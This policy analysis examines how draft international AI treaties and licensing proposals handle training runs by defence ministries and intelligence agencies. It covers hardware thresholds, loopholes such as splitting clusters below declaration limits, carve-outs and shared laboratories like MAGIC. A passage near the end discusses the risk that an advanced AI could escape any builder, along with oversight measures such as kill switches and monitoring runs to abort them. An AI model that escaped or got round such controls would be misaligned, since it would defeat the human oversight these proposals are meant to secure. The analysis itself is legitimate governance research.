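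MIRI's hardware limit has a similar weakness for post-training. A defence ministry could download an existing model and train it past the 10²³ FLOP limit in 73 days, on 16 H100s it never had to declare. The largest models might not fit into the memory of 16 chips, but smaller ones would. Scher and colleagues compare the 16-chip limit only with the 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP thresholds when explaining why they chose it.

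### Drafts without a hardware number

Miotti's treaty requires each party to report "large concentrations of advanced hardware" and their locations, but sets no minimum size. Advanced hardware means chips that can be used to build AI systems above the lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. A single H100 can do that, so nearly every modern AI chip would qualify. What a government must report therefore depends on how it interprets "large". One could report every site with 100 chips and another only those with 100,000, and each could claim to have complied.

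The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no chip threshold either. Scholefield and colleagues want governments to track chips through customs data, financial records and sales reports, and to look for data centres by their energy use. These measures would help an inspectorate find hardware, but they don't set a size at which a site's owner takes on new duties. Their review of Bilge's treaty mentions only its training limits.

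Keep the Future Human sets limits in FLOP/s on the speed at which a model runs. Developers would report models that run faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the combined speed of 101,000 H100s running at full speed on 16-bit numbers. A data centre of that size could run thousands of small models at once without any of them coming near either limit.

### Government computers that do no AI work

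Because MIRI's chip limit depends on capacity, it also covers computers that have never trained a model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that military and intelligence data centres may exceed the limit while "being used for purposes that have nothing to do with AI". The limit would cover a cluster that a weapons laboratory uses to simulate nuclear explosions, or a supercomputer that a signals-intelligence agency uses to break codes.

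Their governments would have to declare these machines within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips and how they are connected, and governments must update it every 90 days. They must also give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and wait for approval. A rival that saw the register could make a fair guess at how much code-breaking an agency can do. The draft allows lighter monitoring of sensitive sites but doesn't exempt them from the register.

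A government would have a weak case if it argued that a supercomputer built from general-purpose processors contains no AI chips. The draft defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, but adds that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. According to the commentary, the agreement requires monitoring of any chips above the limit that an owner could configure to train or run AI. The example of "every supercomputer" also weakens the government's argument.

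There is good reason to cover such machines, because a weapons laboratory could use one for an illegal training run and return to its simulations within three days. A supercomputer with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, running at half speed on 16-bit numbers, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 56 hours. If supervision began only when the laboratory started AI work, inspectors would almost certainly arrive too late. But covering these machines has a serious drawback, because states would have to tell a foreign body about some of their most secret computers to prove that they aren't carrying out illegal training runs, even if they had never considered doing so.

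ControlAI's compute licence is also broad as written. It applies to data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, whatever their computers do, and the brief doesn't mention government sites. Customer checks would add little at a code-breaking agency with its own data centre, since the agency is its own customer. Miotti's reporting duty depends on what the chips could be used for, so it would probably also cover a large enough weapons-simulation computer.

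### Clusters just below the limit

MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s without declaring them. A state could set up a hundred sites of that size before the agreement takes effect, for about $50 million at 2025 prices. If those 1,600 chips worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. At a tenth of that efficiency they would take ten weeks, still far less than the two years one site would take.

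The draft counts chips that are networked to work together as a cluster, even if the connection is slow. Article V prohibits splitting up a cluster to avoid the limit and moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring. New chips would be difficult to divert, because the Technical Body is supposed to track them from the factory until they are in a declared cluster. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore rely mainly on chips it already had.

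Inspectors have no list of 16-chip sites to check, and the parties promise only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters. That may be enough when a government is looking for a private offender, but it is much less convincing when the government itself owns the chips. Scher and colleagues don't expect many unmonitored chips to remain after governments have catalogued the clusters, though they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of these chips, not their share of the total. Even 1,600 unmonitored chips would be easy to overlook next to a data centre of 100,000.

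Slow connections between the sites would delay training, though perhaps not by enough. A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, is 1.6 trillion bits. Sending it once over a 25 Gbit/s link takes 64 seconds. Ten thousand such exchanges would add about a week to a training run, and a hundred thousand would add more than ten weeks. Methods that exchange updates less often would shorten the delay, which is why the draft restricts research into distributed training.

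ControlAI's brief has no rule against splitting chips among data centres to stay below the licence limit. If that limit refers to 16-bit performance, ten data centres with 100 H100s each would all be just below it. Together, at full speed, they could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. The developer would still need a training licence, but no site would need a compute licence, which might otherwise alert the regulator to the run.

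A technical solution would be to build the limit into the chips. Keep the Future Human describes chips that can connect only to others on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster whatever its owner wanted. Aguirre believes that current chips already have the hardware for a first version, but Scher and colleagues think that controls able to withstand a capable state probably need two to five more years of development. Their estimate is more relevant to military sites, where the owner would have the skill and a reason to tamper with the chips.

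## Whether the drafts bind armed forces and intelligence agencies

Miotti's treaty and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty both explicitly cover military AI. The training limits in MIRI's draft don't mention armed forces, but they bind every state that joins, and a defence ministry is part of the state. ControlAI's licensing brief is about companies and doesn't mention defence. None of the four has a general exemption for military or intelligence work like the one in the EU AI Act.

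State runs are training runs by or for a government, its armed forces or its intelligence agencies. A text covers them expressly if it names military or government training, and by implication if it applies the limit to the state itself, or to everybody, without naming the armed forces. A text that does neither is silent. Silence doesn't exempt a defence ministry, but it makes it easier for the ministry's lawyers to argue that the ministry is exempt.

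### The wording of each draft

Article II of Miotti's treaty requires each party to prohibit the "civilian or military" development and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Another paragraph of the same article bans human-level AI for both civilian and military purposes. Intelligence agencies don't appear by name, but "civilian or military" covers them, since some, like the CIA, are civilian bodies and others belong to the armed forces.

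The rest of the treaty is less careful to include the military. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, a party must regulate "any entity" that develops or uses a system, without the words "civilian or military". Article VIII requires civilian developers, but not military ones, to share evidence of dangerous AI development, although the state must report what it knows. A government could argue that Miotti intended the difference, and that its army's mid-sized training runs need no safeguards. This is probably wrong, since an army is an entity, but repeating "civilian or military" would have removed the ambiguity.

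The verb "prohibit" also creates a small problem, because a party undertakes to prohibit military development but doesn't expressly promise to refrain from it. Someone might argue that a state meets this duty by passing a law, whatever its army does afterwards. That argument would probably fail, because in 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that the Genocide Convention, which obliges states to prevent genocide, also forbids them to commit it, even though the relevant article doesn't say so expressly.

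Scholefield and colleagues write that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty "would ideally apply" to models from the private and public sectors, "for civilian or military use". This is the widest wording in any of the drafts, because it specifies both who trains the model and what the model is for. But "ideally" weakens it. Scholefield and colleagues don't qualify the participation of the United States and China in this way, because they consider it necessary for the treaty to work. They seem more willing to give up military coverage than to do without either country, and negotiators could leave out the armed forces and still claim to have followed the recommendation.

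Under Article IV of MIRI's draft, each party "agrees to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and not to permit such runs by any entity within its jurisdiction. In international law, the acts of a country's ministries, army and intelligence services count as acts of the state, so a run by the air force is a run by the party. The duty to report runs above 10²² FLOP and the ban on the most dangerous kinds of AI research also apply to both the party and entities within its jurisdiction. Article IV of MIRI's first version, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, similarly refers to "each Party, and entities within its jurisdiction".

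The commentary leaves little doubt that Scher and colleagues meant the limits to cover training runs by states as well as companies. They list classified data among the sensitive material inspectors might find when reviewing a run's training data. They want protection for public officials who report illegal training. They name covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one of the two main threats to the agreement, the other being countries that never join. They accept that military and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but insist that someone must still verify what those agencies' data centres are doing.

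Recent practice suggests that a treaty can cover national defence without mentioning it, though a government might argue the opposite. The states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention wrote a provision to exclude defence, which they would hardly have needed if leaving it unmentioned had been enough. MIRI's draft therefore strongly implies that defence is covered. An express sentence would still be worth adding, if only so that legislators voting on ratification know that the limit would apply to their own code-breakers.

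As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation covers armed forces at most by implication. Their account of its thresholds and joint laboratory doesn't mention armed forces, but they call the ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP unconditional, and an unconditional ban ought to include a defence ministry.

ControlAI's brief proposes a regulator that would make "companies developing AI models above certain compute thresholds" follow safety rules. The training licence would apply to "AI developers", and the compute licence to cloud providers and data centres. In ordinary English, a defence ministry that trains a model is a developer, and the building that houses its computers is a data centre. But the brief presents the scheme as a way to oversee companies, and nothing in it suggests that ControlAI had governments in mind as developers.

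The brief's list of forbidden capabilities is worded more broadly, requiring for example that AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks", whoever built them. The brief does not mention state training runs, but this wording could be read to include a ministry's system. The penalties in the international edition are better suited to companies, since losing a licence would not affect a ministry that never needed one.

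ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, has broader aims. According to its executive summary, these include stopping "anyone" from developing superintelligence and making the later international institutions withstand rogue development by "state and non-state actors". ControlAI therefore sees governments as a danger too. But the summary states these only as aims, and has no clause that would forbid a defence ministry from training a model. The plan's first phase also relies on national laws and regulators, so it has the same difficulty as the brief.

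### A duty on the state and a duty on a regulator

A treaty duty binds a state as a whole in its relations with other states, so it makes no difference which department breaks it. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also prevents a state from using its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If a parliament ratified MIRI's agreement but did not pass a law that covered the army, and the army then trained a model above the limit, the country would still have broken the agreement.

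The state usually needs domestic law as well, because a treaty rarely binds private companies directly. Scher and colleagues give the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified before passing an implementation act in 1998. The Convention already bound the American government, and the act, together with Commerce Department regulations, made American companies comply.

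Under a licensing scheme like ControlAI's, domestic law may be the only thing that binds armed forces and intelligence agencies. The law requires certain people to get a licence, and anyone it doesn't cover can proceed without one. Other countries would have no grounds for complaint unless a separate treaty obliged the state to license its own ministries. ControlAI's brief proposes national regulators but contains no such treaty.

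Whether a licensing law binds a ministry depends partly on how courts read statutes, and they often presume that a statute doesn't bind the government. In Britain, an Act of Parliament binds the Crown, which includes government departments, only if it does so expressly or by clear implication. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in 2017 when it held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind the Crown and so did not apply in state-run prisons. American courts similarly presume that the word "person" in a statute doesn't include the government. In 2019 the US Supreme Court relied on this presumption to rule that the Postal Service could not use a procedure for challenging patents that Congress had opened to any "person".

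A British court would therefore probably find that the Ministry of Defence needed no licence if Parliament enacted ControlAI's British edition as it stands. The brief uses "companies", a narrower word than "person", and nothing in it clearly implies a wider meaning. Parliament could easily fix this by adding a sentence stating that the Act binds the Crown, as it has in many other laws. But the government normally drafts the bill, so the sentence would be included only if ministers wanted it.

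Even with that sentence, the regulator might be too weak. The British edition puts it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. The regulator's staff would need security clearances and the right to enter defence sites. They would also need enough political support to refuse a licence to a more powerful department.

Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, as a precedent for constant government monitoring of data centres. But the Commission does not license the reactors in the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, which the Navy and the Department of Energy oversee through a joint programme. If AI regulation followed this pattern, an office inside the defence establishment would oversee a defence ministry's training runs, and the civilian regulator might never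 hear of them.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require each state to enforce a pause if the national AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. This is better than a licensing law alone, because a government that let its army ignore a pause would be breaking the treaty. But the duty begins only when the institutes reach that finding, and the institute auditing a military model would probably belong to the same government. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think that tests for critical risks need public auditors with security clearances, and others who expect institutes to be able to do the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction. An institute reluctant to embarrass its own defence ministry could approve the model, and the state would not formally have breached the treaty.

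Miotti's treaty has a similar weakness between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, where each state writes its own safeguards. A government could write lenient safeguards for its army and fully comply with them. It couldn't do this above 10²⁴ FLOP, because the treaty itself sets the rule.

MIRI's draft is more robust than either in this respect. Its Article IX has each country create or empower an agency that penalises "domestic researchers and organizations" for forbidden research. Such an agency might well hesitate to punish scientists at a weapons laboratory, but the research would still be illegal, because Article VIII separately forbids the state from conducting it. The training limits don't depend on a domestic regulator.

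One advantage of licensing is that ordinary courts can enforce it. A regulator can take a company to court, and the company will usually obey the judgment. A state that breaks a treaty answers mainly to other states, which must discover the breach and be willing to act on it. A licensing law is probably the more effective tool for companies, but it is a poor substitute for a duty on the state where armed forces are concerned, because the government would have to enforce the law against itself.

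### Overseas bases, contractors and rented computers

A state's jurisdiction is its legal authority to make and enforce rules. It mostly coincides with the state's territory, but it also extends to things like its ships and, for some purposes, its citizens abroad. Control is actual power, whether or not the law grants it. An occupying army controls a town that legally belongs to another country, and a government may have jurisdiction over a province that rebels control.

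The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both jurisdiction and control to define where its rules apply. A state can request an inspection on another state's territory or in any other place under the other state's "jurisdiction or control", a passage that Scher and colleagues quote as the model for their own inspections. Article VII requires each state to ban people on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the Convention forbids, and separately requires it not to permit those activities in any place under its control. A government therefore can't escape the Convention by arguing that it occupies a place without having legal authority there.

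MIRI's draft mostly uses "jurisdiction" alone. Its drafters may not have given the choice much thought, as they write in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they are "not well-versed in international law". The choice matters less for state runs, because "jurisdiction" restricts only the promise about other entities. A state's promise not to conduct large runs itself has no geographical limit.

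Suppose American forces trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP at a base in Germany, and both countries had joined the treaty. The United States would have broken Article IV by conducting the run, wherever the base was. Germany might also have broken it if the base was within its jurisdiction and it had permitted the run, though German officials might reasonably say they did not know what was happening inside the base.

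The rules on hardware, which are supposed to reveal such a run, are less clear. Under Article V, each party must ensure that all covered chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities. Here "jurisdiction" applies even to the state's own computers. If the cluster is on an American base in Germany, the American government could say that the base is on German territory, and the German government could say that American forces run it, so each might leave the cluster off its list. Another paragraph has parties submit a register of "their" clusters, which suggests that ownership is what counts. A government acting in good faith would declare the cluster on that basis, but one that wanted to hide it could point to the "jurisdiction" wording.

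Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. A base on a remote island might fail this test, as might a warship at sea, although 17 H100s would easily fit on board. The inspection clause obliges the nation "in which the site is present" to let inspectors in. For an overseas base, that means the host, which may have no right to admit them. If the clause used the Chemical Weapons Convention's wording, inspectors could apply to the state that controls the base.

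The word "control" would make the greatest difference in occupied territory. If a company there trained a large model and the occupying army tolerated it, the occupier wouldn't have conducted the run and could deny that the company was within its jurisdiction, but it could hardly deny control. Courts have sometimes stretched "jurisdiction" to cover such situations. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found, over the British government's objections, that Britain had exercised jurisdiction over Iraqis killed during its soldiers' security operations in Basra in 2003. But that ruling came eight years after the deaths and required a court with power over Britain. MIRI's draft sends disputes to the Executive Council, where the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves.

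Taiwan is an awkward case under either wording. China claims the island but doesn't govern it, so by its own definition of its jurisdiction, China would be responsible for training by Taiwanese forces that it cannot stop. Scher and colleagues would avoid the question by having Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections under a separate arrangement. As a precedent, Taiwan already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

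MIRI's draft covers a contractor that trains a model for its own country's defence ministry, because the company is within that country's jurisdiction. If the ministry hires a company in a country outside the agreement, the run still counts as the state's own under general international law, as long as the company acts on the ministry's instructions or under its direction. But a ministry that only bought a finished model could fairly argue that it had not conducted a training run.

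Article VIII of MIRI's draft already contains language that would deal with this. It forbids parties to fund, procure or host banned research, among other things. Scher and colleagues say they wanted to cover work split between countries, such as a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Article IV has no such list. Article I does forbid a party to seek superintelligence "by any means", and the draft presumes that unauthorised training in violation of the limits has that aim. However, if no party conducted or permitted the contractor's run, it is doubtful that the run violated Article IV, and if it didn't, the presumption doesn't apply. Copying a few verbs from Article VIII into Article IV would solve the problem.

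Miotti's treaty handles the purchase better. It would require states to prohibit the transfer, possession and military use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ministry could not legally own the model, wherever it was trained. But the treaty would require parties to negotiate access for independent evaluators only "within their borders", which would exclude overseas bases.

MIRI's agreement covers rented data centres well if the renting country and the host country are both parties. A defence ministry that rents chips abroad is still conducting the run, and the host must not permit the data centre's owner to take part. The chips should also already be under monitoring. If the host is outside the agreement, the only restraint is the ministry's own promise, with no monitoring to check it. The draft would at least make such data centres scarcer over time, because exports of AI chips to countries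 outside the agreement face a presumption of denial.

Conversely, the defence ministry of a country that never joined could rent chips in a member country. The agreement binds the state where the chips are but not the ministry, and Scher and colleagues point out that the chips would still be monitored. They add that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips. ControlAI's brief would require a cloud provider to find out that its customer was a defence ministry, but it has no rule about what should happen next.

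### A defence ministry trains a model

Suppose that a defence ministry trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3, on its own computers and tells nobody. It owns 1,000 H100s and runs them with 8-bit numbers at half speed, as Scher and colleagues assume in their estimates. The run takes about five weeks:

3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 35 days

Under MIRI's draft, the run is illegal unless the Coalition Technical Body has granted an exemption. The ministry has also failed to report it, and if the chips aren't on the register, the state has also broken the hardware rules. The other parties may presume that the aim was superintelligence. They could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the computers. A party must also report and stop any illegal run it discovers, which could matter inside a government even when the party itself is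 doing the training. If a civilian department found out about the ministry's project, the state would have to report its own armed forces.

Miotti's treaty also prohibits the run if an inspector counts every operation as one, whatever its number format. But, as with DeepSeek-V3, converting the 8-bit operations to 32-bit ones would reduce the total to 7.5 × 10²³, which is below the ban's threshold. The run would then fall under the looser paragraph about "any entity", and the treaty's clearest sentence on armed forces would not apply.

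Enforcement would be difficult in either case. Parties are supposed to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto any action, including action against its own defence ministry.

If its limits bind governments, Bilge's treaty would permit a run of this size only in the joint laboratory. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, whether the run is audited depends on the threshold that the AI safety institutes choose. Their auditors would be involved if the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, but the ministry could proceed without them if it were 10²⁵.

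The run is also below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which ControlAI would require a training licence, so neither a company nor the ministry would need one. A company would need a compute licence for the thousand H100s, which have nearly ten times the threshold capacity, but the ministry would need one only if the law bound the government.

With 10,000 H100s, the ministry could train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same five weeks. For a run that size, a company would need a training licence too. In Britain, the ministry would probably need neither licence unless Parliament had said that the law bound the Crown.

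| Text | Deciding words | State runs | The ministry's run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | Unconditional upper ban, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it | Implied at most | Legal only in the joint laboratory, if the limits bind governments |
| Miotti's treaty | "civilian or military" | Express above 10²⁴ FLOP; implied in the band below | Illegal if every operation counts as one |
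| *A Narrow Path*, executive summary | "state and non-state actors" | Named as a danger, with no duty attached | No FLOP limit to apply |
| ControlAI's licensing brief | "companies", "AI developers" | Silent | No training licence needed; compute licence only if the law binds the government |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | "for civilian or military use" | Express, but only "ideally" | Depends on the institutes' threshold |
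| MIRI's draft | "agrees to not conduct training runs" | Implied, strongly | Illegal without an exemption |

A government that wanted its ministry to train such a model legally could also leave the treaty. Miotti's treaty and MIRI's draft both let a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", a phrase also used in arms control treaties. Most governments could easily describe a military emergency in those terms. Miotti's treaty requires six months' notice, after which the ministry could start training.

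MIRI's draft makes leaving much harder. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either hand control of its covered chip clusters to the coalition's leading members or make them permanently unusable. This would apply to every cluster in the country above the 16-chip limit, including the defence ministry's. The state could still face sabotage or military strikes if it later tried to build superintelligence. A government seems unlikely to leave in order to regain the right to use its military computers, because it would have to give them up first.

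## Who may train above the limit: exemptions and shared laboratories

A treaty that bans large training runs can still allow some of them, either by letting an international body approve individual runs, as in MIRI's draft, or by reserving all large runs for a laboratory that the member states share. A defence ministry that can't legally train a large model might apply for an exemption or try to get the shared laboratory's results. Exemptions matter less in ControlAI's licensing brief and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which subject runs above their thresholds to oversight instead of banning them.

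### Carve-outs in MIRI's draft

Article IV(4) of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise carve-outs for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and for anything else that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out may permit a supervised run above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it may instead create a presumption that the Technical Body will approve them. The clause sets no maximum size and doesn't define "safe".

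A defence project could qualify under these words. The clause doesn't restrict carve-outs to civilian work, and an uncrewed supply truck is a self-driving vehicle even if an army owns it. "Safe" probably means unlikely to lead to superintelligence, since that is the danger the agreement addresses. A missile guidance system could be safe in that sense. Article VIII similarly permits research on specific applications, including robots for particular tasks, as long as the research doesn't advance general abilities. It doesn't exclude weapons research.

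The drafters probably had civilian projects in mind. Scher and colleagues say the exemptions are for uses "that provide benefits to society", and none of their examples is military. But governments could argue that military projects benefit society too.

The ministry would have more trouble with a language model for reading intercepted messages, because such a model would have much the same general abilities as a commercial chatbot. The ministry might rely on the words "safety evaluations" and argue that it had to train a large model to find out how dangerous an enemy's could be. The Director-General should refuse, because the run would create the kind of model the limit is meant to prevent. The clause would be clearer if it distinguished testing a model from training one to test it.

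If the Director-General approved the project, the United States or China could still veto it. Neither could use its veto to force through a project the Director-General had refused, because overturning the refusal would leave the general ban in place. Article IV also requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve every run above 10²² FLOP in writing, and the carve-out clause doesn't clearly remove that requirement.

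The main protection against military exemptions is the distrust between the United States and China. Each would almost certainly veto the other's defence projects, but they could also agree to let each other's projects through. The Director-General would find it hard to resist such a deal, because the two governments appoint the Director-General and can jointly recall them. Other countries could complain under Article XI, but the same two governments would decide the complaint.

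The terms would deter most defence ministries in third countries from applying to train above the limit. If Britain's defence ministry wanted to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a system for steering uncrewed vehicles, for example, it would have to give the Technical Body access to all its training code and data. Under Article X, the Technical Body would pass what it learned to Washington and Beijing without filtering it.

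The ministry would find it easier to start from a civilian model. A car company could get a carve-out and train a large driving model, which the ministry could then buy and train further on military vehicles. If the ministry's own run stayed below 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the general limit, Article IV would not require it to tell anyone. The Technical Body could make military use a breach of the company's carve-out, but the clause doesn't require it to.

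### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Every member state would ban training above a set amount of compute, except at MAGIC. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would exempt the same laboratory from their compute cap.

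The member states would control MAGIC collectively. The United States and China might lead at first, with a commitment that all other countries could join. The paper doesn't describe a voting rule or a governing council, so it is unclear whether one large country could block a decision or push one through. The paper suggests a neutral location for MAGIC, such as Singapore.

Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban, but membership wouldn't give a country access to the most advanced research, which only a few people would do. These researchers would go through background checks, work in separate compartments on machines with no internet connection, and agree not to do similar work after they left. Most governments would therefore have to trust a laboratory whose work they couldn't see. As evidence that a large project can keep secrets, the paper cites the Manhattan Project,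 which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. It is a poor example, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while working there.

MAGIC would begin by experimenting with models at about the level of GPT-4, well above the suggested limit. It would look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known bounds. Its first goal would be a "provably safe" model as capable as existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable models, stopping to wait for new evidence if it couldn't prove that they were safe. MAGIC itself would have no permanent cap on compute.

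All members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first to be scientific results from specialised systems, such as medical treatments, which MAGIC would release after checking that they were safe. Later, member states might use its general-purpose systems and divide the profits. MAGIC would share its methods more cautiously, vetting research before showing it even to scientists in member countries, because a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could also make the largest models far more capable.

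The paper has no rule on military use. If member states could run MAGIC's general-purpose systems, a government could give one to its army unless the founding treaty prohibited it. The paper doesn't say whether the safety check before release would catch weapons uses. Equal sharing would make this a larger issue, because a system that helped one member's army would be available to every member. Some governments might find that reassuring, while others would see it as a reason to keep their own military programme.

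Miotti and Wasil would also have MAGIC, the only institution exempt from the cap, enforce it on everyone else, certify national regulators and maintain a "kill switch" for AI emergencies. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would instead divide the work among three bodies: a council to make the main political decisions, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a laboratory to do joint research. This seems better, since the agency reporting on the laboratory would be separate from it.

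### GUARD and the other laboratories

Unlike MAGIC, Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory has a ceiling on its compute, set at 250 times what anyone else could use. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its research would include alignment, or how to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend. They don't say who would run the laboratory, who would receive its models or whether armed forces could use them.

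*A Narrow Path* proposes a similar body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). The plan's executive summary does not specify who would control GUARD, how much compute it could use or who would get the results, and it has no rule on military use. The summary places the science of controllable AI in the last of the plan's three phases.

One reader of the plan suggested that GUARD could raise money as AI companies do, by selling shares and access to its models. That might make the industry less hostile to GUARD, but a defence ministry could then buy access too, unless GUARD refused to serve it.

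Miotti's treaty exempts no laboratory from its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. In Article VI, the parties promise to negotiate an agreement creating an agency that would research "highly powerful" AI in order to learn how to control it. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until then, any country that hosted the agency would have to prohibit runs above the limit on its territory, including the agency's own, so the agency would have to gather its evidence from smaller models unless the later agreement exempted it. Even if the agency lifted the ban, Article II would still prohibit human-level AI at any level of compute, and Article VI doesn't let the agency change that.

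| Route above the limit | Who controls it | What it may train | Who receives the results | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carve-outs in MIRI's draft | Technical Body, with American and Chinese vetoes | Approved projects, with no maximum size | The developer | No rule |
| MAGIC | Member states, with no voting rule | Models at GPT-4's level, then more capable ones if provably safe | All members, after safety checks | No rule |
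| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Not described by Scholefield and colleagues | Models up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not described | Not described |
| GUARD | Open in the executive summary | No figure in the summary | Open in the summary | No rule in the summary |
| Agency in Miotti's treaty | For the parties to negotiate | Nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP until it lifts the ban | Benefits for all countries, by measures still to be agreed | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP while the ban lasts |

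### Would a shared laboratory be any safer?

A reader of Miotti's treaty argued that it was right to leave out MAGIC's exemption. The reason for capping compute is that nobody knows how to build human-level AI safely. If that is true, it shouldn't matter whether the builder is OpenAI, the American military or an international laboratory, because the AI could escape from any of them.

The reader also saw a dilemma in where to set the limit. If it is so low that exceeding it is certainly harmless, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, the laboratory can't safely exceed it either. The reader thought people might accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that exempts a supposedly more responsible group. Defence ministries would probably be among the first to complain.

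The usual reply is that a single laboratory would have no competitors. Miotti and Wasil think MAGIC could study powerful AI without being drawn into a race, and that governments would have a say in decisions that companies now make alone. An army that fears falling behind has a reason to skip safety tests, and a laboratory with a monopoly doesn't, at least while the ban on everyone else holds. So who builds the system matters if the danger comes from haste, but much less if it comes from not knowing how to control the system, which working slowly wouldn't fix.

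The dilemma also overlooks the number of runs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each run just above the limit had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. A hundred runs by different governments and companies would have a total risk of about 9.5%:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

One run in a shared laboratory would have a 0.1% risk, which may still be too high but is far lower than 9.5%. The argument fails for superintelligence if, as MIRI's researchers believe, building it with current methods would very likely kill everyone, because even one run would then be too dangerous.

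MAGIC's rule about stopping is a better answer to the objection. A laboratory that builds only what it can prove safe won't build an AI system that nobody can control. Miotti and Wasil concede that experts don't know how to prove a system safe in this way, so if MAGIC followed its rule, it would stay at roughly GPT-4's level until somebody found out how. That would remove most of the objection.

The rule probably would not hold, because the member states would have given up their own large projects in return for medical and economic benefits and would be impatient to see some. Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that testing finished systems is not enough, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. The same would be true of a system trained in MAGIC's own building. They propose watching each run constantly and aborting it at signs of danger, which works only if the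 signs appear in time.

Researchers also need to study powerful models to learn how to control them. This is a good argument for an exempt laboratory under Miotti's treaty, which would ban even possessing a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The argument is weaker under MIRI's draft, because researchers could keep studying existing large models.

A shared laboratory might also have benefits unrelated to accidents. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the benefit of an international project to a monopoly on developing AGI and limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. Somebody who mainly fears that one government will use AI to dominate the rest could therefore support a shared laboratory even if it were no better at preventing accidents. But that argument depends on who controls the laboratory, and the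 MAGIC paper is vague about that.

### MIRI's later stage

Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the alternatives to their plan, citing the MAGIC paper. They reject it for now because nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, and putting an international body in charge wouldn't change that. Their exemptions are consistent with this view as long as they cover only specialised systems, since a large model that can only drive a car is unlikely to take over the world.

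They leave open a later joint project. The conditions they suggest for lifting the limits include a field of alignment research with several years of success, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a "globally-monitored AI development project". In their illustrative six-stage path, the full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage, work on the problems of superintelligence follows in the fifth, and superintelligence is safely introduced in the sixth. They think the halt could last for decades.

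Besides a shared laboratory, the term "globally-monitored" could cover a project that one country's defence ministry owned and ran, if foreign inspectors were watching it.

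## Inspecting classified data centres and training runs

MIRI's draft would let a navy train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the general ban's threshold, but American and Chinese inspectors would first have to check the navy's code and sign their approval at the base. The training would take about six days on 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

Getting permission would probably take longer. Article IV has no special procedure for armed forces, so the navy would go through the same steps as a company.

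### Approval for a military run

Suppose France joins the agreement and its navy wants to train a model on secret sonar recordings to identify submarines. The government first reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body. The recordings can stay at the base, where the Technical Body's staff inspect them under supervision. A log records what the staff open, and the navy can take precautions against copying. But the staff must have access to all the data. If the navy withholds any of it, the Technical Body can refuse the run for that reason alone.

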